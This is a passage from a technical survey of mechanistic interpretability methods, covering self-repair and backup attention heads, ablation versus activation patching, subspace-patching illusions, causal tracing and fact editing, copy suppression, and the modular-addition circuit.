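Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a bolder claim, that self-repair in general is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. They studied four models that had to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons from its normal strength (1), through none (0), to its reverse (−1), and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. For most of them the result was close to a straight line:

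contribution = a + g × signal strength

Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if g is negative, so that it contributes less when the signal is stronger. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response where they checked. However, they reversed the signal rather than deleting it, and reversing a signal need not shorten the residual stream.

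The straight lines are good evidence against a switch that stays off until a component fails, but they don't rule out something else taking over the component's job. A counterweight with a = 0 and g = −1 contributes −1 when the signal is intact and 0 when it is gone, so it only stops opposing the answer. With a = 1 and g = −1, it contributes 0 at first and then 1, as a backup should. The eight backup heads in GPT-2 small contributed 0.57 before the ablation and 1.68 after it. As a group they never opposed the answer, so "release of opposition" describes them poorly.

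Several mechanisms can operate at once. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair into parts using an exact identity:

loss at the output = lost direct contribution − released suppression − net response of other components − effect of normalisation

When the ten heads that contributed most to the right name were ablated in GPT-2 XL on the name task, the network made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32 of this, and all other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The 0.51 is a net total, so it may also include some components opposing the right name less.

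Gupta and colleagues also compared Pythia models of different sizes. In each one they estimated the effect of an ablation that removed exactly 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the 410-million-parameter model, repair restored 0.55 logits, so the lead ended slightly higher than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the lead still fell by 0.38 logits. The small model had about 1.1 logits of suppression available to release, and the large one had only 0.2. Judged by total effects, these heads would therefore look useless in the small model and important in the large one, although the lost contribution was the same. The trend also appeared in a second family, OPT, but the evidence comes from one task, and the largest models remain untested.

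### OR and AND

The simplest kind of redundancy needs no response from other components. Suppose components A and B each either carry a signal (1) or do not (0). The network produces the behaviour (1) when at least one carries the signal under an OR rule, and only when both do under an AND rule. In the last two rows of the table, the researcher starts from a corrupted run in which neither component carries the signal, then copies in A's activity from the intact run.

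| Experiment | A | B | Behaviour under OR | Behaviour under AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A patched in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When two components form an OR, single ablations suggest that neither matters, while single patches suggest that either can produce the behaviour by itself. When they form an AND, single ablations suggest that both are essential, while single patches suggest that both are useless. Using only one method would therefore miss one of these two kinds of circuit. Gong and colleagues point to Chen and colleagues (2025), who combine interventions in both directions for this reason.

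Ablating two components together abolishes the behaviour whether either one is sufficient (OR) or both are needed (AND), so the joint result is informative only in comparison with the single ablations. If complete loss of the behaviour counts as an effect of 1, the single effects add up to 0 under OR and 2 under AND, while the joint effect is 1 in both cases. If the components added to a score without interacting, the joint effect would equal the sum of the single effects. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, which makes these heads closer to the OR case than the AND case.

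They are not a perfect example of OR, however, because A and B in the table both carry the signal in the intact run, whereas a true backup carries it only when the main component fails. Ablating either a true backup or an irrelevant component in an intact network has no effect. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant component can be identical on every measurement taken from the intact network (activity, gradient and the effect of single ablation) and still behave differently once the main component is gone.

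### When every patch works and no ablation does

Patching and ablation can also disagree in a network that only adds numbers together. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that in some cases patching any single component flips a decision but ablating any single one does not.

Suppose a network answers "yes" when a score is above zero and "no" when it is below. The score is 0.5 plus the outputs of three components. On one input, where "yes" is correct, each component outputs 1 and the score is 3.5. On another, where "no" is correct, each outputs −0.5 and the score is −1. A researcher intervenes on the run where "no" is correct.

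| Intervention | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | no |
| Patch one component from the "yes" input | 0.5 | yes |
| Set one component to zero | −0.5 | no |
| Set all three to zero | 0.5 | yes |

A patch changes the score by the difference between a component's outputs on the two inputs, here 1.5. Zero ablation changes it by the size of the output on one input, here 0.5. Neither quantity limits the other, so a component can have a large effect under patching and a small one under ablation, or the reverse.

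No component in this example responds to the loss of another, so the pattern does not prove self-repair. The pattern also depends on reading only the final answer, because the score shows that each ablation removed half the distance to the threshold. If the researcher had ablated a component by inserting its output from the "yes" input, as resample ablation might, the ablation would have been identical to the patch.

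Khemais's theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. Khemais also found a site in a small transformer trained on an artificial task where one patch pushed the output beyond its target, while ablating that site left most of the relevant answers correct.

### Ablating suspected backups together

A researcher can test whether one component compensates for another by removing both, but it is hard to know which components to remove together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. The name task involves at least eleven heads in main and backup roles.

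Gong and colleagues reduce the search by starting from a set of components already known to matter. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the known set in place and once with it removed, and calculate

growth = size of effect with the known set removed − size of effect with it in place

A backup head should have large positive growth. Heads that are irrelevant or matter equally in both conditions should have growth near zero. Measuring growth for the 141 heads other than the three name movers takes fewer than 300 ablations.

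The score ranked a random one of the eight documented backups above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. A control experiment ablated other groups of three heads instead of the three name movers. These groups lay at similar depths, and ablating them did similar damage and changed the output by a similar amount. The figure then fell to 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

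A head could become more important after an ablation without compensating for it, so Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the intact network. With the backups unable to respond, the correct name's lead fell by a further 0.57 logits, which is direct evidence that their response had been reducing the damage from the ablation.

The method did less well on other tests. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with the eight heads their method ranked highest, the lead differed by 0.99 logits from the lead after removing the documented backups. Eight random heads did only a little worse, at 1.24, although the method's choices matched the documented backups much better across the model's whole set of predictions. On other mechanisms, the growth score agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the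 average rank correlation was only about 0.12. Someone must also supply the known set, so the method cannot find backups for a component that nobody has identified.

Redundancy can extend beyond a few heads. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) removed all eight heads from one layer at a time in a small transformer. On average, this barely changed the model's ability to cope with corrupted inputs.

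Neuroscientists use joint interventions for the same purpose. Hu and colleagues describe experiments by Li and colleagues (2016) on a region of mouse cortex that is active on both sides of the brain while the animal prepares a movement. Silencing one side disturbed the activity there, but it recovered quickly once the silencing ended. After the experimenters silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the animal had to move. The results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

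### Whether a cause must be irreplaceable

A component with a backup can seem like less of a cause, because a cause makes a difference to its effect and researchers ablate components to find out which ones make a difference. By this reasoning, if the model gives the same answer without the name movers, they did not cause it. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the layers that compensate for its loss, but they do not settle the question.

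Philosophers have discussed this problem for decades. Suppose an arsonist sets fire to a barn while an accomplice stands by, ready to light it if the arsonist fails. The barn would have burned without the arsonist, but the arsonist plainly burned it. Philosophers call this preemption, and a dormant backup head is like the accomplice. In symmetric overdetermination, by contrast, two people drop lit matches at the same moment, and either match would have been enough. Two heads that both copy the name are like these matches.

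J. L. Mackie (1965) argued that a cause need only be a necessary part of some set of conditions that are together enough to produce the effect. The arsonist's match, the dry hay and the air are together enough to burn the barn, but the hay and air alone are not. The accomplice makes another sufficient set possible, but the match is still a necessary part of the first set.

David Lewis (1973) proposed following the chain of events. The arsonist's match lit the hay, and the burning hay set fire to the walls. By the time the hay was burning, the accomplice had left, so the fire in the walls depended on the burning hay, which depended on the match. For Lewis, a chain of such dependences is enough for causation, even if the final event does not depend on the first. He set symmetric cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them.

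Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005) turned the idea into a test for causal models. The test lets researchers hold certain other variables fixed when they ask what would happen without the candidate cause. In Halpern's later version, set out in the 2016 book that McGrath and colleagues recommend, those variables stay at their actual values. The accomplice in fact did nothing. If we hold that fixed and remove the arsonist's match, the barn does not burn, so the match was a cause. When two matches are dropped together, the 2005 definition counts each match as a cause, while the later one counts the pair as the cause and each match as part of it.

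In a neural network, researchers can prevent backups from compensating by holding them at their original outputs. When Gong and colleagues did this and removed the name movers, the lead fell to about 1.72 logits, compared with 2.29 when the backups were free to respond. The name movers therefore contributed more to the intact model's answer than the ordinary ablation indicated. But the lead was still positive on average, so this experiment does not show that the choice of name depended on them. Other components could still compensate. Measuring a direct effect prevents this by holding every later component fixed.

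However, the test can overstate a component's contribution. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy networks. In both, a component adds 2 to a score. In the backup network, a later component outputs 0 while the earlier one works and 2 if it fails. In the erasure network, the later component always cancels what the earlier one adds.

| Score | Backup network | Erasure network |
|---|---|---|
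| Intact | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier component removed | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier component removed, later one held fixed | 0 | −2 |

With the later component held fixed, the test gives a change of 2 in both networks. This is the right result for the backup network, because the earlier component supplies the score. In the erasure network, nothing from the earlier component ever reaches the output, yet the test can still count that component as a cause of the score being 0, which is not a useful description of its role. An argument from overdetermination therefore needs evidence of a real backup as well as a large direct effect and a small total effect.

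Being irreplaceable is a poor requirement for having a causal role. A head that copies names still copies them even if another head could have done it. If the backup head uses the same operation, it may help confirm the description of the first head. A head could also be irreplaceable without doing anything specific to the task, for example if it adds the same vector on every input.

Whether a component can be replaced matters for claims about uniqueness and control. Someone who says that only certain heads copy names, or that deleting them will remove the ability, needs to rule out backups. Rushing and Nanda report that on ordinary text the so-called backup heads sometimes move names even without any ablation. A head that looks like a backup on one set of prompts may therefore be a main name mover on another, so anyone who claims that a component is irreplaceable has to specify the inputs.

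### Temporary silencing and permanent removal

Such a claim must also specify how long the system has to adjust. In the zebra finch experiments mentioned earlier, which Hu and colleagues credit to Otchy and colleagues (2015), temporarily silencing the song region disrupts the song, which makes the region look indispensable, but the song comes back after permanent damage. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate failure to disturbed downstream circuits, but recovery alone could also mean that other regions had taken over the work. Under either explanation, the bird can eventually sing without the region.

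An ordinary ablation resembles the temporary silencing, because the researcher measures the damage immediately and the network's weights do not change. Any compensation must therefore come from responses the network already has. The missing output may also disturb later layers, as in the bird. The total effect combines this disturbance, which makes the component look more important than it is, with compensation, which makes it look less important.

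A closer equivalent of a permanent lesion would be to remove the component, train the network further and check whether the ability returns. If it does, the network can learn to work without the component, but the intact network may still have relied on it.

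## Restoring a component's activity and moving it to another input

After ablating a component, a researcher has to use the resulting damage to infer what the component contributed. Activation patching inserts activity from a known source, so the change in output can also show what information that activity carries.

Patching can go in either direction between two runs. In the clean run, the model receives the original prompt and behaves as usual. In the corrupted run, an altered prompt removes or changes the behaviour. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether the clean activity is necessary, and is a form of resample ablation. The two tests can give different results, as they do for components linked by an OR or an AND.

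A component that passes the first test is sufficient only together with whatever the corrupted run still contains. In the earlier example of the capitals of Italy and France, the restored activity only has to supply the country.

If each layer reads only the previous layer's output, copying a layer's entire state from the clean run makes everything after it identical to the clean run. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in a model that predicts values in tables and recovered about 100% of the clean prediction at every layer. They took this as consistent with a highly distributed representation, but any network built this way would give the same result.

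Their results for single heads are more informative. When the value to predict was a × b + c, ablating one head in layer 0 did about five times as much damage as ablating any other, but restoration worked best for heads in layers 6 and 13. So ablating a head can do a lot of damage even when the head carries too little information to repair a corrupted run. On a second task, restoring the clean output of one late head moved the prediction away from the clean one by 25.5% of the gap between the runs. The two runs had probably diverged so much by that layer that the clean output was no longer compatible with the rest of the corrupted run's activity.

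The type of corruption affects how to read a recovery score. Suppose the correct name leads the incorrect one by 3 logits in the clean run. If the corrupted prompt swaps the names' roles, the lead becomes −3. An intervention that only removes the model's preference between the names brings the lead to 0, which counts as 50% recovery although it has restored nothing. If the corrupted prompt instead gives the model no reason to prefer either name, the lead starts at 0 and the same intervention scores 0%.

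### Moving a head's activity to a different question

Restoring a component's activity returns it to the prompt it came from, so a successful repair does not show that the activity would have the same effect in another prompt. Quirke tested whether it would, using heads from the ablation screen described earlier. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Mistral with 7 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion. The tasks came from five families of simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and times.

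In Qwen, ablating the five heads selected for time problems lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on any other family. Simple classifiers could also tell from the selected heads' activity which family a prompt belonged to. Quirke then restored the heads' clean activity at some token positions only, and calculated

recovery = (damage before restoring − damage after restoring) / damage before restoring

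For the leading head by itself, restoring activity in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, and restoring it in the answer repaired 6%. This head is therefore needed while the model processes the question. For the leading head on Qwen's arithmetic problems, restoring activity in the prompt repaired only 2% of the damage, and restoring it in the answer repaired all of it. Ablation had shown that both heads were important but had not shown this difference.

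The time head is a good candidate for carrying the requested operation. If it does, moving its activity from "What time is it 3 hours after 5?" to "What time is it 3 hours before 5?" should push the answer from 2 towards 8. In Quirke's version of this test, moving the head's activity from addition prompts to subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, multiplying its probability by about 3.4.

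In a control, however, the two prompts asked for the same operation in different forms. The source answer rose by 1.338 nats even though there was no operation to switch. Other candidate answers rose too, including impossible ones. The head had carried over broad information about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add. Its activity may be so unspecific because it is in the first layer, where heads read only the token vectors.

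Other heads whose activity in the prompt repaired most of the damage had almost no effect when moved:

| Model and task | Head's rank in the screen | Damage repaired from the prompt | Change in source answer after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 1 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 3 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 3 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 1 | 1.02 | +0.001 |

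In all, eight heads or groups of heads passed the repair test in the prompt, and none of them transferred an operation cleanly.

These failures would be stronger evidence if the method reliably detected successful transfers. Quirke tested this with a function vector, a direction known to encode a task. Adding the vector to Qwen prompts that left the task unspecified raised success on comparisons from 0.267 to 0.800, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The head transfers also had to overcome an explicit opposing instruction.

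Quirke also trained a two-layer transformer three times on addition and subtraction modulo 10. One of the three networks formed a compact state for the requested operation. Adding the direction for the other operation switched that network's answers 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. But neither experiment shows that moving a head's activity can override an explicit instruction in a full-sized model.

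The negative result is therefore limited. Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of the 15 pairs of model and task family, with 25 problems per family and incomplete statistical testing. MLP layers or combinations of components might carry an operation that single heads do not. Quirke also tried adding a residual-stream vector that separated plus from minus in Qwen's handling of problems such as (a ± b) × c. The operation never switched in 32 trials each way, which puts the likely success rate below 11%. In one of the two directions, the vector barely changed the output, so that failure is weak evidence.

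Quirke's results show that necessity, decodability, repair and transfer are separate properties, and that a head can have the first three without the fourth. But failing to transfer an operation does not rule out every role, because what should transfer depends on the role claimed for the head. For example, an induction head that has read A B C A B outputs information about the token C. Moving that output to another prompt should raise the logit for C there, but it should not transfer the operation of induction.

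### Patching a single direction

A head's activity mixes many kinds of information, so researchers often patch only one direction within it. If v is a vector of length 1, the patch is

new activity = old activity + (p′ − p) × v

where p and p′ measure how far the old activity and the source activity extend along v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by gradient descent, looking for the direction whose patch best produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

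They illustrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't use h₁. It uses h₂, but h₂ is always 0, so only h₃ carries the input to the output. The table shows the result of patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
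| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction has the same effect as patching h₃. The difference between the runs comes from h₁, which doesn't affect the output, but the patch writes part of that difference into h₂, which does. No ordinary input can do this. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the mixed direction carries x through the network.

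Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. Some heads signal which position holds the repeated name, and the name movers use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found that it did not contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then measured how much of the correct name's lead each patch removed.

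| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its unread part | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Makelov and colleagues tested each direction by removing its unread part, which cannot affect later components. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output. For the residual-stream direction, they removed the part that does not affect where the name movers attend. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its unread part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction with an even stronger effect. The residual-stream direction passed the same tests,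 and they accept it as faithful to the model's computation.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider such effects to be facts about how networks represent information. They point out that activity will naturally vary in directions that don't affect later components, so a good direction can include a part with no effect on them.

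They show this with h₃ in the tiny network. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output and patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction that everyone accepts. But this happens only if the remaining vector is left at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. Rescaling also gives 5 for the mixed direction, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. The test therefore cannot separate the good direction from the bad one in this network, and the evidence for an illusion has to come from GPT-2.

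Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles in the tiny network depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden values puts the mixed direction in the place of h₃. They argue that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to combine an MLP's activity with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP patch flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that measuring a patch's effect as a percentage of the lead can mislead. If only two names are possible and a patch lowers the probability of the right one from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the lead, though the probability barely changes. The warning is fair, but the model's lead on this task averages about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Several components share the signal,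 so one that could remove nearly half of such a lead would matter even if it rarely flipped the answer alone.

The two groups agree on more than their exchange suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching the learned direction switched the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. If there were good evidence that a patch worked through an unused pathway, they would treat it as an interesting sign of latent structure. It might well be, but it would show what the network can do when someone intervenes on it. It would support a claim about how the network handles ordinary prompts only if the pathway were also active on those prompts.

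### Why a part can do more than the whole

The GPT-2 results contain a puzzle. One direction in the MLP had a large effect although patching the whole MLP had almost none, and even the accepted residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' states, and let w be the gradient of the output, which measures how strongly the output responds to a change in each direction. To a first approximation,

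effect of patching the whole state = w · Δ

effect of patching direction d = (w · d) × (d · Δ)

The effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others together move the output the opposite way. In two dimensions, take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. If w is instead (0, 1), the output doesn't depend on the difference between the runs, so patching the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern.

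DAS usually trains its direction to make the desired answer as probable as possible, which favors directions of this kind. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared directions trained this way with whole-state patching at 18,221 sites, across 78 tasks and six models of up to 1 billion parameters. At 16,489 of these sites, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. Most of this difference disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state, so it came largely from the training objective.

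At 4,300 sites, the learned direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other region of the same layer. Most of these changes were small; the median was 4% of the effect of swapping the entire input. Holding later attention patterns fixed removed about three quarters of the combined effect, so the changes ran largely through attention.

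A bigger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the information. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching beside every learned effect, which takes only a few extra runs. This comparison would have given reason to doubt the MLP direction in GPT-2, but it measures only the size of an effect. In the tiny network, the mixed direction and the whole state both give an output of 5, so the comparison would not reveal the problem.

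### Locating facts and editing them

Researchers have also used restoration to find where a model stores facts, in the hope of changing them. In causal tracing, they add random noise to the vectors of the tokens that name a subject, so that the model can no longer identify it. They then restore clean activity at one position in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, and restoring clean activity in the right place can bring much of it back.

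Meng and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, found the largest average effects in early to middle MLP layers. They chose a layer in that range for ROME, which replaces a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output matrix. ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored.

Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better in layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. They scored each edit by

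rewrite score = (new probability of false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 in layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. An edit that works in almost any layer also cannot confirm where the original fact was stored. Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. Tracing was somewhat informative when they designed the edit to resemble it, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give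 the right answer anyway. Even then, the choice of layer predicted the edit's success much better than tracing did.

Makelov and colleagues later showed that a ROME edit is often close to an intervention on a single direction in the MLP's activity. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. So the edit may insert a new answer through a dormant pathway, whether or not the layer helped recall the old one. They also trained directions that, when patched, switched GPT-2 XL's answer from one fact to another, although patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect.

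Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on a single pair of facts learns only to return the second answer. This is a good reason not to treat the direction as the model's representation of a fact, but it matters less for the point about editing, because ROME also inserts one chosen answer at a time.

Causal tracing may still be right about where the model uses a fact, because it concerns the activity that supports the original answer, while editing concerns the places where a new answer can be forced in. The difference matters for edits meant to remove a harmful behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that such an edit might suppress the behaviour through a route the network does not normally use for it, and leave the original route in place. They tested patches rather than edits, so how often this happens is still unknown.

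## Stating the operation exactly and testing the statement

Patching can show that a component carries some piece of information. To show that its operation can be specified, a researcher also has to state a rule that computes the component's output from its input and could replace the component. "This head handles names" is too vague to be such a rule, because it fits a head that copies names, suppresses them or marks where they occur, and hardly any experiment could contradict it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of a valid mechanistic explanation and also requires a step-by-step causal chain.

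### Copy suppression

Labels often reflect the task on which someone happened to find a component. On the name task, head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of the right name, so Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the same head opposes the token that an induction head would predict, which makes it an "anti-induction" head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain both behaviours with one rule:

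1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already appears in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers that token's logit.

For example, when the prompt is "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" as the next word. The head attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

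McDougall and colleagues first looked for this rule in the head's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would output if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a single token, and for 95.7% of tokens it attended most to that same token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute their logits, so the head might instead attend to any token similar to the current one. When they tested this alternative, the match was much weaker.

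These calculations describe idealised inputs. To test the rule on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except what the rule describes. At each position they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that output they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token in question. They replaced the rest with its mean and calculated

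effect explained = 1 − D(rule kept) / D(head removed)

D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is 0 when they are identical. "Head removed" means that the head's direct effect, which accounts for most of its influence on the model's loss, is mean-ablated. The result was 76.9%.

McDougall and colleagues also measured the change in the model's loss, and the rule accounted for 82% of the head's average effect but only 45% of the average size of its effect. The first number is higher because increases and decreases in loss can cancel out in the average effect. They also ran the test on other heads in the last three layers, and many scored above 50%, although none matched this head's 76.9%. The baseline for that score should therefore be what an unrelated head would get, not zero.

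The test was also lenient because the head itself still supplied the strength of its attention and the size of each reduction, while the rule only decided which parts to keep. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say exactly when, or how strongly, the head suppresses a token. In a stricter test, they recalculated the head's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, and recovered 25%. So the rule describes the head's main function well, but it cannot yet replace the head.

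### Writing a replacement by hand

A researcher can build a substitute from the rule alone, without copying anything from the original. Cammarata and colleagues did this for curve detectors, neurons in an image-recognition network that respond to curved edges at particular angles. They set the weights of an artificial version by hand, using what they had learned about the neurons.

If the network works as before with the substitute in place, the rule is sufficient for the task. But the substitute may work differently from the original. For example, replacing the part of a network that does addition with a pocket calculator would not explain how the network adds. The test is more informative when the substitute must also reproduce the component's errors and intermediate values.

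### Swapping values between runs

If an algorithm has several steps, a researcher can test its predictions about intermediate values by swapping those values. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It is activation patching from a source input into a run on a base input, where the algorithm predicts the new output in advance. The researcher has to specify which part of the network holds which of the algorithm's variables, then make the same swap in the network and the algorithm.

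Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task about four shapes. The answer is true if the first two shapes and the last two shapes both match, or if neither pair does. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, stores the result, and compares it with the result for the second pair. Another could store the first shape and do everything else later. Both always give the right answer, but they can differ after a swap, for example when the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square and the source input is square, square, triangle, square.

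| | Stores whether the first pair matches | Stores the first shape |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the base input | true | pentagon |
| Value on the source input | true | square |
| Normal answer on the base input | false | false |
| Answer after swapping in the source value | false | true |

The swap changes nothing under the first algorithm, because both first pairs match. Under the second algorithm, the network compares a square with the base input's second shape, a pentagon. Neither pair now matches, so the answer becomes true.

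The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer / swaps tested

A score of 100% means the algorithm predicted the result of every swap. With only two possible answers, a score near 50% may be no better than guessing.

Ablation is a special case of this framework. Geiger and colleagues represent the component by a single on–off switch, which cannot take values such as "match" or "pentagon", so ablating the stored value could damage performance equally under both algorithms in the table.

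### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) combined several of these tests in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the result wraps round to 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. They concluded that the network turns numbers into rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is a turn of 240° and 7 is a turn of 210°. Together they make 450°, which ends at the same place as 90°, or 3 o'clock, and 8 + 7 is 3 modulo 12.

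The network uses five such clocks, which run at different speeds. For inputs a and b, and a speed w = 2πk/113 with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52, the proposed algorithm is:

1. Turn a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb.
2. Combine these to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for sines.
3. For every possible answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)) and add up the results for the five speeds.

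A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest total. One clock would be enough in principle, but the nearest wrong answer would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, against 1 for the right one. With five clocks at different speeds, a wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one clock usually scores much lower on others.

The algorithm has testable consequences for the network's weights, internal activity and output. The matrix that turns MLP activity into logits should use only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and an approximation built from ten such directions had an error of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Activity along those directions should follow the sine or cosine of w(a + b), and these functions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of its variance. Removing the five frequencies reduced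 performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues also replaced the network's logits with the algorithm's formula, fitting only one coefficient for each speed. The formula explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits, and the replacement lowered the loss on unseen sums from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The lower loss is weak evidence for the mechanism, because any formula that strongly favours the right answer would do well on this task. The 95% figure is stronger evidence, because the formula also had to match the logits of the 112 wrong answers to each sum. The evidence from the MLP is stronger still, because it concerns a step before the answer.

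*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) applied the same readout test to an image-generating model trained to add numbers shown as pictures, and found the same trigonometric identities. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms, so the algorithm has to be checked again in each new network.

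### Two readings of the same networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Researchers who trained networks on such groups disagreed about what the networks had learned.

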